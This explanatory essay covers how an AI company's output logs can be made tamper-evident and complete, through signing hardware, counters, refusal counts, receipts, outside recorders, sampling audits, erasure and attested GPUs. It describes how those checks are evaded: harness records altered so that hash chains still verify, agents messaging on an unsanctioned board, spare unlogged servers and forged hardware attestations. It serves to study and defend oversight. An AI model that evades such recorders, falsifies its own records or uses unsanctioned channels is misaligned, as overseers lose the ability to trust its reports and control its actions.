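Requiring several people to approve each signature does not necessarily solve the problem. Thieves stole $1.46 billion on 21 February 2025 from a wallet that the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit had protected this way, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*.

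NCC Group's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that a transfer needed at least three signers, who used a web interface called Safe{Wallet}. The attackers changed the interface and left the multi-signature scheme intact. Forensic findings quoted by The Daily Hodl (2025) indicate that they replaced one of the interface's files on 19 February at 15:29 UTC. The new code targeted Bybit's wallet and activated at the wallet's next transaction, almost 47 hours later.

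The signers saw what looked like a routine transfer, but the code sent their signing devices a transaction that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, used a Ledger, a small device that holds a private key and has its own screen. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that he admitted not checking the transaction on that screen before signing.

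The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that the security firm Sygnia traced the attack to the computer of a developer at Safe, the maker of the interface. Safe also investigated and reached the same conclusion as Bybit's investigators about how the attack worked, according to CryptoSlate's *Bybit exploit tied to Safe developer machine vulnerability*.

The authorized signers therefore approved the wrong transaction themselves, so the theft didn't depend on stolen keys or forged signatures. Requiring three signers added little protection because they all relied on the same interface.

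An audit log is harder to protect in this way. A Ledger's screen can show its owner where the money is going, but most server HSMs have no such screen, and one would hardly help. The "yes" and "no" versions of the 14:03 batch have different roots, but both look like random characters. To approve a root meaningfully, a second person would need to recompute it on another machine, from answers captured independently of the recorder. Most of the protection would then come from that second capture.

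### When the device itself is flawed

The first step of the inference can fail even if nobody misuses the module. In October 2017, researchers at Masaryk University and elsewhere disclosed a flaw, known as ROCA, in software by the chipmaker Infineon. The software generated RSA keys inside identity cards, security tokens and the security chips of many computers. It chose the secret prime numbers from a set with so much structure that an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one. The researchers estimated that calculating a 2,048-bit key would take less than 100 years on one processor core, and an attacker could divide the work among thousands of rented cores.

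Some of the affected devices had certificates under FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3. They were smaller than the HSMs that companies install in data centres, but were meant to protect keys in the same way. An attacker could still have had a copy of such a key, even if a statement that it was generated inside the chip and never left it was accurate. Certification makes this kind of mistake less likely, but a verifier still depends on the manufacturer's design and the laboratory's tests.

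### Who administers the module

*Attested Append-Only Memory*, by Chun, Maniatis and colleagues (2007), distinguishes an honest owner whose software has been compromised from a malicious owner. An honest owner can set up the trusted device, but a third party has to do it if the owner may be malicious.

An AI company that runs its own HSM can protect its signing key from thieves, but it holds both the recorder's login and the administrators' cards, so it can have any root signed at any time. The HSM therefore doesn't protect a customer in a dispute with the company. An auditor could administer the module instead and give the company an account that can only request signatures. The company could still submit a false root, but it would need the auditor's help to change the module's rules, delete its usage log or restore a backup.

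Companies can also rent HSMs from cloud providers, either as a dedicated module that the customer administers or as a signing service that the provider runs. The provider controls the building and the hardware, so a verifier has to trust the provider as well as the manufacturer. But the provider may also keep a record of signing requests that the company's administrators can't edit. If the provider accepts requests from anywhere, anyone who steals the company's cloud login can use the key without breaking into the recorder's machine.

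Backups weaken step 1. A non-exportable key would be lost if its only module failed, so many products can copy keys to another module or export them in encrypted form for a quorum to restore. The key then exists in the module and in every backup. Anyone who can restore a backup can sign on a second device, and the first device's usage log will not record those signatures.

It is probably better not to back up an audit log's signing key. Anyone with the public key can still check old signatures after the private key is lost, whereas losing an encryption key means losing the data. If the module fails, the company can generate a new key in another module and publish the new public key alongside the last root that the old key signed. The auditor should confirm the change, because a company that can replace its key at will can also use the new key to start a second version of the log.

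### Counters that only go up

An ordinary HSM doesn't remember what it has signed, apart from the lines in its usage log, so it will sign two different roots for the same batch. Chun and colleagues propose a trusted device that remembers. It contains logs to which the host can add values but in which it can't replace any. The device gives each new value x the next sequence number, H, and computes a digest of everything so far:

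```
d_H = h(H ‖ x ‖ d_(H−1))
```

This resembles an ordinary hash chain, except that the host can't recompute it, because the device holds the digests and signs its answers. The host may delete old values to save space, but the device will then report them as forgotten. Chun and colleagues emphasise that the device limits a dishonest host to one answer per request, which may still be false.

Levin, Douceur and colleagues (2009), in *TrInc*, reduced the device to little more than a counter and a key. The host keeps the log, and the device signs statements of this form:

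```
(I, i, c, c', h)     where c' ≥ c
```

The symbol I identifies the device, and i identifies the counter. The counter's old value is c, its new value is c', and h is the digest the host wants signed. After signing, the device sets the counter to c', and nothing can lower it.

Suppose the company started its log and its counter at midnight. The 14:03 batch is the 506th, so the device moves the counter from 505 to 506 and ties that step to R. A verifier accepts one signed step for each batch and checks that the steps are consecutive.

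| What the company tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Signs a second root for batch 506 | The counter has already passed 505, so the device can't repeat the step |
| Hands over batches 505 and 507 but not 506 | The step for 507 starts at 506, which reveals the gap |
| Hides everything after batch 506 | The verifier sends a random number, and the device signs it with the counter's current value |
| Runs a second device with another history | Both series are free of gaps, so the parties must agree in advance which device and counter to use |
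| Holds batch 506 open for a week and rewrites it | The device signs it, and the number is correct |
| Signs a batch with a false entry 81 | The device signs it, and the number is correct |

In the third row, the company could refuse to answer, but the verifier would then know it was withholding something. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old reply.

The counter makes backdating harder for an intruder with live access. He can write a March date in an entry, but he can't get a number the counter reached in March, because it has already passed those values. If he signs millions of batches for later use, the counter jumps by millions, and the company will notice when it seals its next batch. But the numbers show only the order of the signatures. A module with its own clock could add the time, but the verifier would have to trust whoever sets the clock. If the company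 sets it, an outside anchor is better evidence.

Levin and colleagues argue that such a device can hardly be simpler. To sign n messages, it needs at least log₂(n) bits of memory. With fewer bits, it would be in the same state before two different messages, and its owner could get it to sign conflicting statements. Signing a year of batches, 315,360 in all, takes only 19 bits.

Small devices can still contain mistakes. TrInc's device stores each signed statement before it advances the counter, so that a power failure can't destroy a statement the host still needs. An owner who cut the power between those two steps might get two statements for the same number, so the device checks its memory when it restarts and deletes any statement above the counter's current value.

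Backups can also defeat a counter, because a company that restored its key and an old counter value to a second device could sign batch 506 again. Each TrInc device therefore has its own key and identity, and verifiers rely on the manufacturer never to make two alike.

A counter without gaps shows that no signed batch is missing, but outputs that never reached a batch leave no gap. Levin and colleagues describe a similar problem in file sharing, where a user wants to hide that she has received piece a of a file. She first reports that she has one piece, a. After receiving b and c, she reports that she has two pieces, b and c. She has used each number only once but has concealed a. They solve this by requiring each statement to include the piece she received most recently. The company could count outputs instead of batches, but the recorder would still determine which outputs were counted.

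The counter must also be inside the module that holds the signing key. If the host sent the number 506 with R, an ordinary HSM would sign that number each time the host submitted it. Some modules can run owner-written programs, including one that enforces a counter, but a verifier would then need evidence of which program the module was running.

### The 1997 proposal to certify a program's output

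A counter does not secure the fourth step, because the device signs a digest without checking where it came from. Schneier and Kelsey (1997), in *Remote Auditing of Software Outputs Using a Trusted Coprocessor*, tried to close this gap by letting a third party verify that a particular program had run and had produced the claimed output.

One of Schneier and Kelsey's applications for their tamper-resistant device, the Authenticator, was a contest for the highest score in a computer game. A player could easily fake a screenshot, and a device that signed any number the computer sent it would sign a fake score too. They concluded that the Authenticator had to help calculate the score, so they split the game into two programs. The larger ran on the player's computer, which they assumed the player could tamper with, and the smaller ran inside the Authenticator. In their prototype, the smaller program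 tracked things the player needed to survive, such as lives, ammunition and remaining time.

The Authenticator's program had to be essential to the game and hard to work out from its inputs and outputs. Otherwise a player could write a replacement and run it on the computer. The distributor encrypted the program so that only the Authenticator could decrypt it, which prevented players from substituting one that would certify false scores. Schneier and Kelsey advised putting more of the software inside the device when the output was more valuable.

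They acknowledged that the device couldn't certify arbitrary software and that adapting existing programs to the scheme was extremely difficult. They had divided only one program, the game, and left the general problem to further research.

A company's HSM plays no part in producing an answer, so by this standard it can't certify that the model produced one. Dividing a language model in the same way would be hard. Suppose the module chose each word from a list of probabilities that the server had calculated. A dishonest server could give "no" a probability of 99.9%, and the module would almost always choose it, so the server would still control the answer. To prevent this, protected hardware would also have to calculate the probabilities, which is nearly all of the model's computation.

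## Missing records: outputs never logged and records never produced

A company can hide an answer by sending it from a spare server that doesn't log its outputs, without forging a signature or resetting a counter. Every entry in the logged batch will still match its digest, the HSM will sign the root, and the anchor and the witnesses will accept it, because none of them received any record of the missing answer.

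An integrity check compares a record with a digest made earlier, so it cannot detect an answer that was never recorded and has no digest. To check that the log is complete, a verifier must compare it with a second account of what happened from someone other than the company.

### Why checking the log is not enough

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of this. Applied to the company, the proof compares two possible histories of the 100 seconds before 14:03:20. In one, the model gave 100 answers and the recorder logged them all. In the other, the spare server also gave a 101st answer, which was not logged. The entries, root, signature and anchor are the same in both histories, so any check that uses only these must give the same result in both. A result of "complete" would therefore be wrong in the second history. More signatures or independent checkpoints would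 not help, because they cover only the entries that the company submitted.

Showing that a log is incomplete is much easier than supporting a claim that it is complete. If good outside evidence shows that the system gave even one answer that has no log entry, the log is incomplete. To support a claim of completeness, a verifier needs an account that would have revealed any missing answer.

Financial auditing standards, as Zhao explains, separate occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (the books record every event). Auditors test completeness by starting from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, and looking for the matching entries, because starting from the books would show them only what the company had written down.

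Brömme proposes automatic checks for missing events, but only where an independent source defines which events to expect. If the company publishes a schedule for its anchors, a watcher knows to expect 864 a day and can detect a missing one. Outsiders can't check for missing answers this way, because they don't know how many the company should have given.

Neither numbering the entries nor using a hardware counter shows that a record was never produced. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that sequence numbers in signed system-log messages can reveal messages lost on the way to the log, but do not determine which events should have produced a message.

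Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested the limits of such records on coding agents. These agents are run by a harness, a program that passes messages to the model, calls tools for it and records the run. The researchers gave one harness a hash chain over its own record, then made it leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others, and the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

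That result follows from how hash chains work. The finding from an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, is more surprising. When the model sent several tool calls in one message, SWE-agent rejected the message and recorded neither the message nor the rejection. With one of the models tested, such gaps affected 19 of 28 runs, although nobody had deliberately left anything out and each record looked complete.

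Reading such records carefully doesn't help much either. Dai and colleagues asked two AI models whether each record was a faithful account of its run. The first model called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, along with 5 of 13 honest records. The second called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, along with 11 of 14 honest records. Neither model could reliably tell records with a missing reply from honest ones.

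### Counting refused requests

Kamimura's proposal for recording refused requests is meant to provide some evidence of completeness from the log itself. The current version, 04 from October 2026, is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. It was motivated by the case of xAI's Grok, which, according to the draft, generated millions of harmful images in January 2026 while xAI claimed that its moderation was working. Outsiders could not check how many requests Grok had refused.

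Under the draft, the system records an ATTEMPT when a request arrives, before any safety check begins. It later adds exactly one outcome for that attempt: DENY if it refused, GENERATE if it produced the content, or ERROR if it failed. Over any set of finished requests, this gives

```
attempts = denials + generations + errors
```

Suppose the company receives 1,000 requests in a day, refuses 120, answers 870 and fails on 10. The table shows how trying to hide one of the 870 answers would affect the equation.

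| What the company does | Attempts | Denials | Generations | Errors | Do the two sides match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records everything | 1,000 | 120 | 870 | 10 | Yes, 1,000 and 1,000 |
| Drops the outcome | 1,000 | 120 | 869 | 10 | No, 1,000 and 999 |
| Drops the attempt and its outcome | 999 | 120 | 869 | 10 | Yes, 999 and 999 |
| Never registers the request | 999 | 120 | 869 | 10 | Yes, 999 and 999 |
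| Records the answer as a refusal | 1,000 | 121 | 869 | 10 | Yes, 1,000 and 1,000 |

The equation fails only when an outcome is dropped but its attempt is kept. A verifier should also match each outcome to its attempt by number instead of comparing totals, because an attempt with no outcome and another with two would cancel out in the totals.

Dropping the pair and never registering the request produce the same totals but leave different evidence elsewhere. If the company registered the attempt with a transparency service before dropping the pair, the service's Merkle tree still contains it. An auditor will find it if she gets the list of attempts from the service rather than from the company. Kamimura states that removing a pair preserves the equation, and that detecting the removal requires a commitment to the whole set of records, such as the service's log or an anchored batch with a fixed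 number of events. Neither contains a request that the company never registered.

Recording the attempt early is useful because the company does not yet know whether the answer will embarrass it. But this benefit also depends on how soon the company registers the record. The draft suggests registering records daily for voluntary transparency, within minutes for regulated systems, and within seconds for the highest assurance. A company that registers once a day can review the day's answers before deciding which pairs of attempts and answers to leave out.

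An attempt without an outcome may be waiting for a human reviewer. Under the draft, operators should document how long outcomes usually take, but there is no deadline, so the company could describe a missing outcome as pending for months.

The previous version of Kamimura's draft claimed that creating the attempt record first "prevents" selective logging. Version 04 instead describes what this order makes detectable. It states that a verified refusal record "does not prove that no unlogged generation occurred", and that the scheme can't detect a system that bypasses logging entirely. The draft lists no known external implementations. Kamimura's own organisation has published a proof of concept, but nobody has assessed it against the draft, and no regulator, court or audit has accepted a package of these records as evidence.

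The equation can still reveal accidental software faults, such as a crash between the request and the outcome. It mainly makes it harder for a dishonest company to hide an answer, because the company has to decide to hide it before registering the attempt.

### Receipts held by users

The customer received the answer, so she can provide a second account of it. Her own copy is weak evidence, though, because the company can claim she invented it. A receipt signed by the company would be much stronger.

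The AI company could return a signed receipt with each answer, containing a digest of the request and answer and a promise to anchor the entry by a set time, such as 14:05. At that time, the customer's software would ask for a proof of inclusion. If the company couldn't supply one, the customer could show others the signed promise instead of asking them to take her word. Certificate logs already issue something similar. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* notes that the signed timestamp they return is a promise to include the certificate within a fixed delay.

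*AEX* (Guan, 2026) describes a way to attach such signatures to the responses of existing language-model services. Each signature ties the customer's request to the complete answer she received. When the answer arrives piece by piece, the final signature comes with the last piece, so a dishonest service could send the whole text and cut the connection just before signing. To limit this, a service can also sign checkpoints partway through, each covering everything sent so far. The customer's software can mark the signature as required, and a service that won't sign should then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. Guan has tested a prototype only locally, with simulated services.

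A receipt covers only one answer, but the root of the jointly signed account state in the design by Xing and colleagues commits to all of the customer's conversations. If the company later produced her account with one conversation missing, the account's root would not match the one on her device.

User receipts work only if software keeps them and somebody checks them against the log. The user must also want the record to exist. A user who requests and receives an abusive image of another person has no reason to report that the log omits it, and the person in the image never had a receipt. Receipts also don't help when an AI agent works inside the company, because no outside user holds one.

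### A recorder run by another party

A recorder outside the company's control can reveal missing records even when the affected users would not complain. Zhao gives an invented example in which an AI agent sends emails for a firm. The agent's signed, hash-chained log verifies, but it lists only three external emails with attachments. The mail gateway, which a different team runs, shows four sent from the agent's account.

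The gateway recorded a fourth email that isn't in the agent's log, but its record doesn't show why. The agent may have sent the email by a path its log doesn't cover, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao concludes that nobody can tell whether the agent broke the firm's rules with this email until another record shows who sent it.

Dai and colleagues tested such a comparison. They placed a recorder between each harness and its model, and logged the processes that the agent started and the files it changed. They then compared this outside record with the harness's own, looking for events missing from either one. The comparison exposed all 28 runs in which they had made the harness falsify its record.

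In a later test, they fixed the comparison rules before the runs began, then altered copies of the records. The comparison found 29 of the 30 omissions, as well as the real gaps in SWE-agent's records, and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test, using the exemptions named in advance, had wrongly flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records, mostly because the outside recorder never saw the last tool output of a run. Two unaltered records of the same events will differ in harmless ways, so someone has to write rules for those differences before the comparison is useful.

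These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that nothing bypasses the recorder. In the later test, the researchers enforced this by giving each run a network connection whose only exit was the recorder, and no outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. This is harder for a company with several data centres. Agents can also find unplanned paths. Brömme recounts that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board around the Hugging Face attack.

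The other assumption is that whoever runs the recorder is honest. To check their own recorder, Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in those runs, and every one matched byte for byte. A firm that rents its model can do the same check. The company in the example runs its own model, so both the provider's copy and the log would come from the company itself.

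A gateway that records answers must be able to read them. A network recorder outside the company's encryption could count connections and measure their size, but could not distinguish a "yes" from a "no". If another party decrypts the traffic, it can read every customer's conversation, which many customers would reject. Zhao therefore recommends that the second record keep only the fields needed for the check, with limits on access and retention. A digest of each answer would be enough to reveal a missing entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues instead suggest that the operator keep the gateway but run it on hardware that attests to its code.

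The services that an agent calls can record those calls. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent and its operator hold none of the signing keys, so they can't forge or alter a receipt. The scheme needs at least one honest service, because if all the services colluded with the operator, they could agree on a false story. Actions that an agent takes on its own machine, without calling a service, produce no receipts. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

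### Bills and computing time

Totals from other records can reveal large-scale omissions. If customers' invoices add up to 87,264 answers in a day and the log contains 86,400, the company has left out 864. An auditor should collect the invoices from customers or payment records from a bank, since a company that hides answers can also adjust its own billing system. The comparison misses answers the company doesn't charge for, such as those from free trials and internal use.

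The electricity or processor time that a model uses is harder to hide, especially when the company rents its machines from a cloud provider that measures both. But answers differ in length and the same processors may also train models, so any estimate of the number of answers will be rough. A 2% error would conceal 1,728 answers a day at the company's usual rate. Computing totals could therefore reveal a second service running without any log, but almost certainly not one missing answer at 14:03.

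### Test requests

An auditor can also create the second record herself. She sends requests as a customer, keeps the answers, and asks for the matching log entries only after the company has anchored the batches. If she asked earlier, the company could add any missing entries before anchoring.

Suppose the company omits a share p of its outputs, chosen at random. Each test request has a probability of 1 − p of appearing in the log, and all n of them appear with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor therefore catches at least one omission with probability

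```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each of the auditor's 300 tests independently has a 1% chance of being left out of the log, the probability that all of them appear is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. The auditor therefore has about a 95.1% chance of finding at least one missing.

| Share of outputs omitted | 100 tests | 300 tests | 1,000 tests | 3,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63.4% | 95.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
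| 0.1% | 9.5% | 25.9% | 63.2% | 95.0% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% | 25.9% |

If a company omits a small share p of its outputs from the log, an auditor needs about 3/p tests for a 95% chance of detecting an omission. If the company omits 1% of its outputs, or 864 a day, that is about 300 tests. If it omits only one of its 86,400 daily outputs, the auditor would need about 259,000 tests, three times the company's daily traffic.

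Sending more test requests doesn't help if the company omits only the kinds of answers the auditor never requests. The p in the formula is the share omitted among requests like the auditor's, not the share omitted overall. A company might drop every answer that its filter flags as dangerous and log everything else. If the auditor asks only about recipes and train times, p is zero for her tests, and she would find no omissions even after 300,000 of them. She has to guess which kinds of answers the company would want to hide and ask for those, which may mean requesting harmful material.

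Tests also fail if the company can recognise them. New accounts that send evenly spaced requests from an audit firm's network are easy to spot, and the company can pass by logging only those accounts perfectly. Each audit reveals the accounts it used, because the auditor must identify the entries she wants to see. For the next audit, she would have to open new accounts, vary the wording and timing of her requests, and pay as ordinary customers do.

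A better sample would come from real customers. If a few thousand of them agreed to keep their receipts, the auditor could choose 300 at random after the company had anchored the batches. Those requests would be ordinary traffic, so nothing would distinguish them from other requests at the time. The result would apply only to customers willing to take part, and people who use a model for something illegal probably wouldn't volunteer.

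### Anchors that outlive the text

A record can also go missing after the operator has properly logged and anchored it, because the anchor doesn't preserve the text. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore treat storage as a separate arrangement that the operator must make with the customers or regulators who may need the evidence.

When the company fails to produce entry 81, a verifier can't tell from the anchor whether a disk failed, the company is withholding the text, or someone destroyed the decryption key. An encrypted copy held by an outside party rules out a failed disk as the explanation, but not a missing key. In Figuera's scheme, for example, an agent's owner who loses her private key can no longer read any of her past receipts, even though the public log still contains them all.

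Random tests work better for finding missing texts than for checking completeness, because the log lists every entry that should have a text. Each month the auditor could pick 300 entries and require the company to produce and decrypt their texts. If 1% of the texts were missing, she would have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of them. The company can't prepare by recognising her requests in advance, because she chooses from entries it has already anchored. It could still delete texts after a test, so the tests work best when repeated regularly.

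### Logs that hold only hashes

Some designs avoid storing the text. Kamimura requires a hash of each prompt and forbids storing the original, so that a log of refused requests doesn't become a collection of harmful material. A hash of the output is optional.

A hash-only log doesn't contain the text of requests, so a verifier can check what a request said only if someone else kept the text. If the customer saved her request exactly, the verifier can hash it and compare the result with the log. Changing a single space produces a different digest, so a paraphrase or an inexact retyped copy is useless for this check. A regulator could count the refusals in such a log but could not judge from it whether the company was right to refuse, because the requests can't be read there.

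Hashing protects long, unusual texts much better than short ones. Nobody can compute a prompt from its digest, but anyone can hash a list of likely prompts and look for a match. At a million hashes a second, a list of a billion prompts takes under 17 minutes. If the company hashed the disputed answer separately, an outsider would need only two guesses, "yes" and "no".

Kamimura recommends limiting who can query the records and how often, and how long the company keeps them. The query limits protect digests only while the digests stay inside the company's system. Anyone who copies them can test guesses on their own computer without those limits.

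Guan recommends a stronger remedy, in which the customer's software adds a long random value, called a nonce, before hashing:

```
without a nonce:   H(answer)
with a nonce r:    H(r ‖ answer)
```

An outsider who guesses "yes" can no longer check the guess, because he would also have to guess r, which is infeasible for a 256-bit value. Guan applies this to requests, and the company could protect answers in the same way. Identical answers also get different digests, so outsiders can't use the digests to tell that two customers received the same answer. A verifier now needs both the text and r, so losing r has the same effect as losing the text. Kamimura's draft defines the prompt hash without a nonce such as r.

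### Erasing a conversation from a log that never forgets

Data protection laws such as the EU's GDPR can require a company to erase a person's data on request. An append-only log is built to make deletion detectable, and once a digest is on a public blockchain, the company can't remove it. The usual compromise is to encrypt each text, put only its digest in the permanent log, and destroy the key when the company has to erase the text. Kamimura recommends supporting this method, known as crypto-shredding.

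It works only if nobody can rebuild the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues derive their keys in two steps, using HKDF, a standard function for producing keys from a secret:

```
K_t     = HKDF(master secret, batch t)
k_(t,i) = HKDF(K_t, entry i)
```

This lets the company give an auditor the keys to three entries without exposing the other 97 in the batch. But deleting the key for entry 81 doesn't make the entry unrecoverable, because the company can compute the key again from the batch key, K_t. Bindschaedler and colleagues point out that the company must destroy or replace K_t instead. Destroying K_t would make the other 99 entries unreadable too, unless the company first re-encrypted them under new keys. The company can also recompute K_t from the master secret, so it would have to replace that secret as well.

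A separate random key for each entry would be simpler to erase, but at 32 bytes a key, the company would have to store about 2.8 megabytes of keys a day. To erase a key, it would also have to find and destroy every backup of it.

The digest stays in the log after the company destroys the key. If the text was short and was hashed without a nonce, anyone with the digest can still recover the text by hashing guesses and comparing the results, so destroying the key erases very little. The company should therefore include a nonce in the hash and destroy the nonce along with the key. The time of the conversation and any account identifier in the record also remain. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR. They say it depends on the jurisdiction, whether the remaining data can be linked to a person, and how long the company keeps that data.

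A dishonest company could also destroy the key to entry 81 and claim that the customer had asked it to. The design by Xing and colleagues makes this harder. When a user deletes a conversation, the system replaces the conversation's root with one that marks the deletion and still commits to the earlier state. The user and the server both sign the resulting account root, so the company can't show a deletion that the user never approved. A simpler log could get much of the same protection by recording the customer's signed erasure request.

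Every log needs a date after which the company may delete texts without a request. Kamimura suggests keeping records for at least six months, two years or five years, depending on the level of assurance, but also lists shorter retention as a defence against guessing. If the customer first disputes her answer after that date, the anchor will still show that the 14:03 batch existed, but she may have the only readable copy of the answer.

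## Did the stated model produce the logged output? Attested hardware and recomputation

A verifier who can decrypt entry 81 still doesn't know whether the model gave the answer recorded there. The company's signature shows only that somebody with access to its key submitted the batch. To link the answer to a real run of the model, the company can use hardware that reports which program it is running, or the verifier can rerun the request on a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers.

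### How a processor reports what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from all other software on the machine. AI servers usually use a type called a confidential virtual machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the host's operating system never holds. A server administrator can switch the virtual machine off but isn't supposed to be able to read or alter what happens inside it. Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the design separates who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data.

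When the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes the software it loads, producing a digest called the measurement. An attestation is a statement, signed by the hardware, that contains the measurement. In the exchange described in IBM's *Beyond bits and bytes*, the verifier sends a random number to make sure the reply is fresh, the application requests a report, a protected component signs it, and the verifier checks the signature against Intel's certificates.

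The verifier trusts the signature because a chain of certificates connects it to the manufacturer. According to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026), Intel provisions each processor that supports its TDX technology with keys certified under Intel's root key. In AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, a security processor inside each chip signs reports with keys unique to that chip, and the certificates lead back to AMD. To check the signature, the verifier needs the manufacturer's public root key and, from the AI company, only the report and its certificates.

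### One boundary around the recorder and the model

A recorder is only as reliable as the server that sends it data, so the model has to run inside the same protected boundary as the recorder. That boundary also has to include graphics processors (GPUs), because large models run mainly on them.

NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs support attestation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a GPU that starts in a confidential state and exchanges encrypted data with the protected virtual machine. The verifier receives a report on the virtual machine from the processor and another on the GPU from NVIDIA's hardware. The GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed.

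The company could build an attested recorder as follows:

1. It publishes the program that runs the model and records its answers, along with a digest of the model's weights, the numbers that the model learned in training.
2. The processor starts the program in a confidential virtual machine and measures it.
3. The program checks the weights against the published digest and creates a signing key that never leaves the virtual machine.
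4. The program requests an attestation that covers its public key as well as its measurement.
5. The program signs each entry with the new key as soon as the model finishes its answer.

In symbols:

```
attestation     = Sign_chip(measurement, H(public key ‖ random value))
entry signature = Sign_program(request, answer, weight digest)
```

A customer who disputes an answer weeks later did not send the random value when the attestation was made. The company could instead use a value from a public randomness beacon and anchor the attestation with the log, which would date the attestation the same way it dates log entries.

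*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft that was due to expire on 2 October 2026, proposes a similar chain. Each signature on an answer covers digests of the request, the answer and the weights, and refers to a deployment record that contains the public signing key and a hardware attestation. The draft does not require the attestation to cover the key, so a dishonest company could put a genuine attestation next to a key that it keeps on an ordinary server and use that key to sign whatever it liked, which step 4 prevents.

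Running a model in protected hardware slows it relatively little. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) summarises results from NVIDIA's earlier Hopper generation, in which models ran at close to normal speed when calculation was the bottleneck, but more slowly when the system had to move a lot of data. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, Morrison puts the computing overhead of her company's certificates for AI runs at 10%, though this is a vendor's own figure from a talk.

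### What the verifier learns and what she assumes

If every check succeeds, the verifier learns that a particular program signed this entry while running on genuine hardware. She can then read the program to see whether it copies the model's answer into the entry unchanged. Unlike with the earlier tools, she doesn't have to trust the company's administrators for this claim, but she does have to trust some additional people and components.

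| Assumption | How entry 81 could be false if it fails |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer certifies only keys that are inside genuine chips | Someone with a certified key signs a "no" on an ordinary computer |
| The published program is the measured one, and reviewers understood it | The program changes answers for certain accounts, in code that nobody noticed |
| The measurement covers everything that affects the answer | The program loads different weights or hidden instructions after it starts |
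| The hardware has no exploitable flaw | The company alters the answer in memory, or forges the measurement |
| The customer's request reached this machine | Another server tells her "yes" |

Checking the second assumption requires a reproducible build, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program. Without one, the verifier can't connect the measurement to any code she has read.

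*Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) says AMD's attestation report covers the initial image of the virtual machine. Anything loaded later, including the model's weights, is covered only if the measured program checks it and records the result. Systems with several GPUs have another gap. *The Serialized Bridge* found that customers who rent part of a Blackwell server can verify the state of their GPUs, but can't yet tie the software that manages the connections between those GPUs to the attestation.

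The last assumption can fail if there is a spare server without a recorder, which attestation doesn't rule out. It can also fail less obviously, when the customer checks one machine and talks to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted connection. None stopped an attacker from relaying a genuine server's attestation while the customer sent her data to a different machine. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

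*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes tying the attestation to the particular connection. For an audit log, the customer's software can also require the attested key to sign her request and its answer together. A relay could still read her conversation, but it couldn't change "yes" to "no" without invalidating the signature. The signature protects against tampering only while the key remains inside the protected hardware.

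### Attacks that need access to the machine

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access could cheaply extract secrets from these environments using an interposer, a small circuit board fitted between the processor and a memory module. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of the devices used in two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, at $50 to $1,000. The Battering RAM device was the cheaper, at under 50 euros according to KU Leuven, one of the universities involved. Intel acknowledged that attackers could use either method against the attestation keys of SGX, its older technology for protecting part of a program.

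Those attacks applied to DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that works on DDR5, the memory used in newer servers. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, while earlier work had estimated the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign false attestations on any computer.

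Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They also ran a language model's user interface with no protection while it passed the attestation check. An AI company that did the same could sign a false entry 81 on an ordinary server, and all the verifier's checks would succeed. An inspection of its server room might find nothing, because the company could remove the interposer once it had the key.

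In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can also forge an attestation without stealing a key. On Intel TDX, the researchers gave their own virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and the hardware signed a valid report on a program that wasn't running. The attack requires control of the server's software and one brief visit to install a device with $159 of parts. The rest is done in software. The researchers claim that this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, where earlier ones had only read data (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

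Intel and AMD accept these findings but don't consider them failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded similarly to DDRop.

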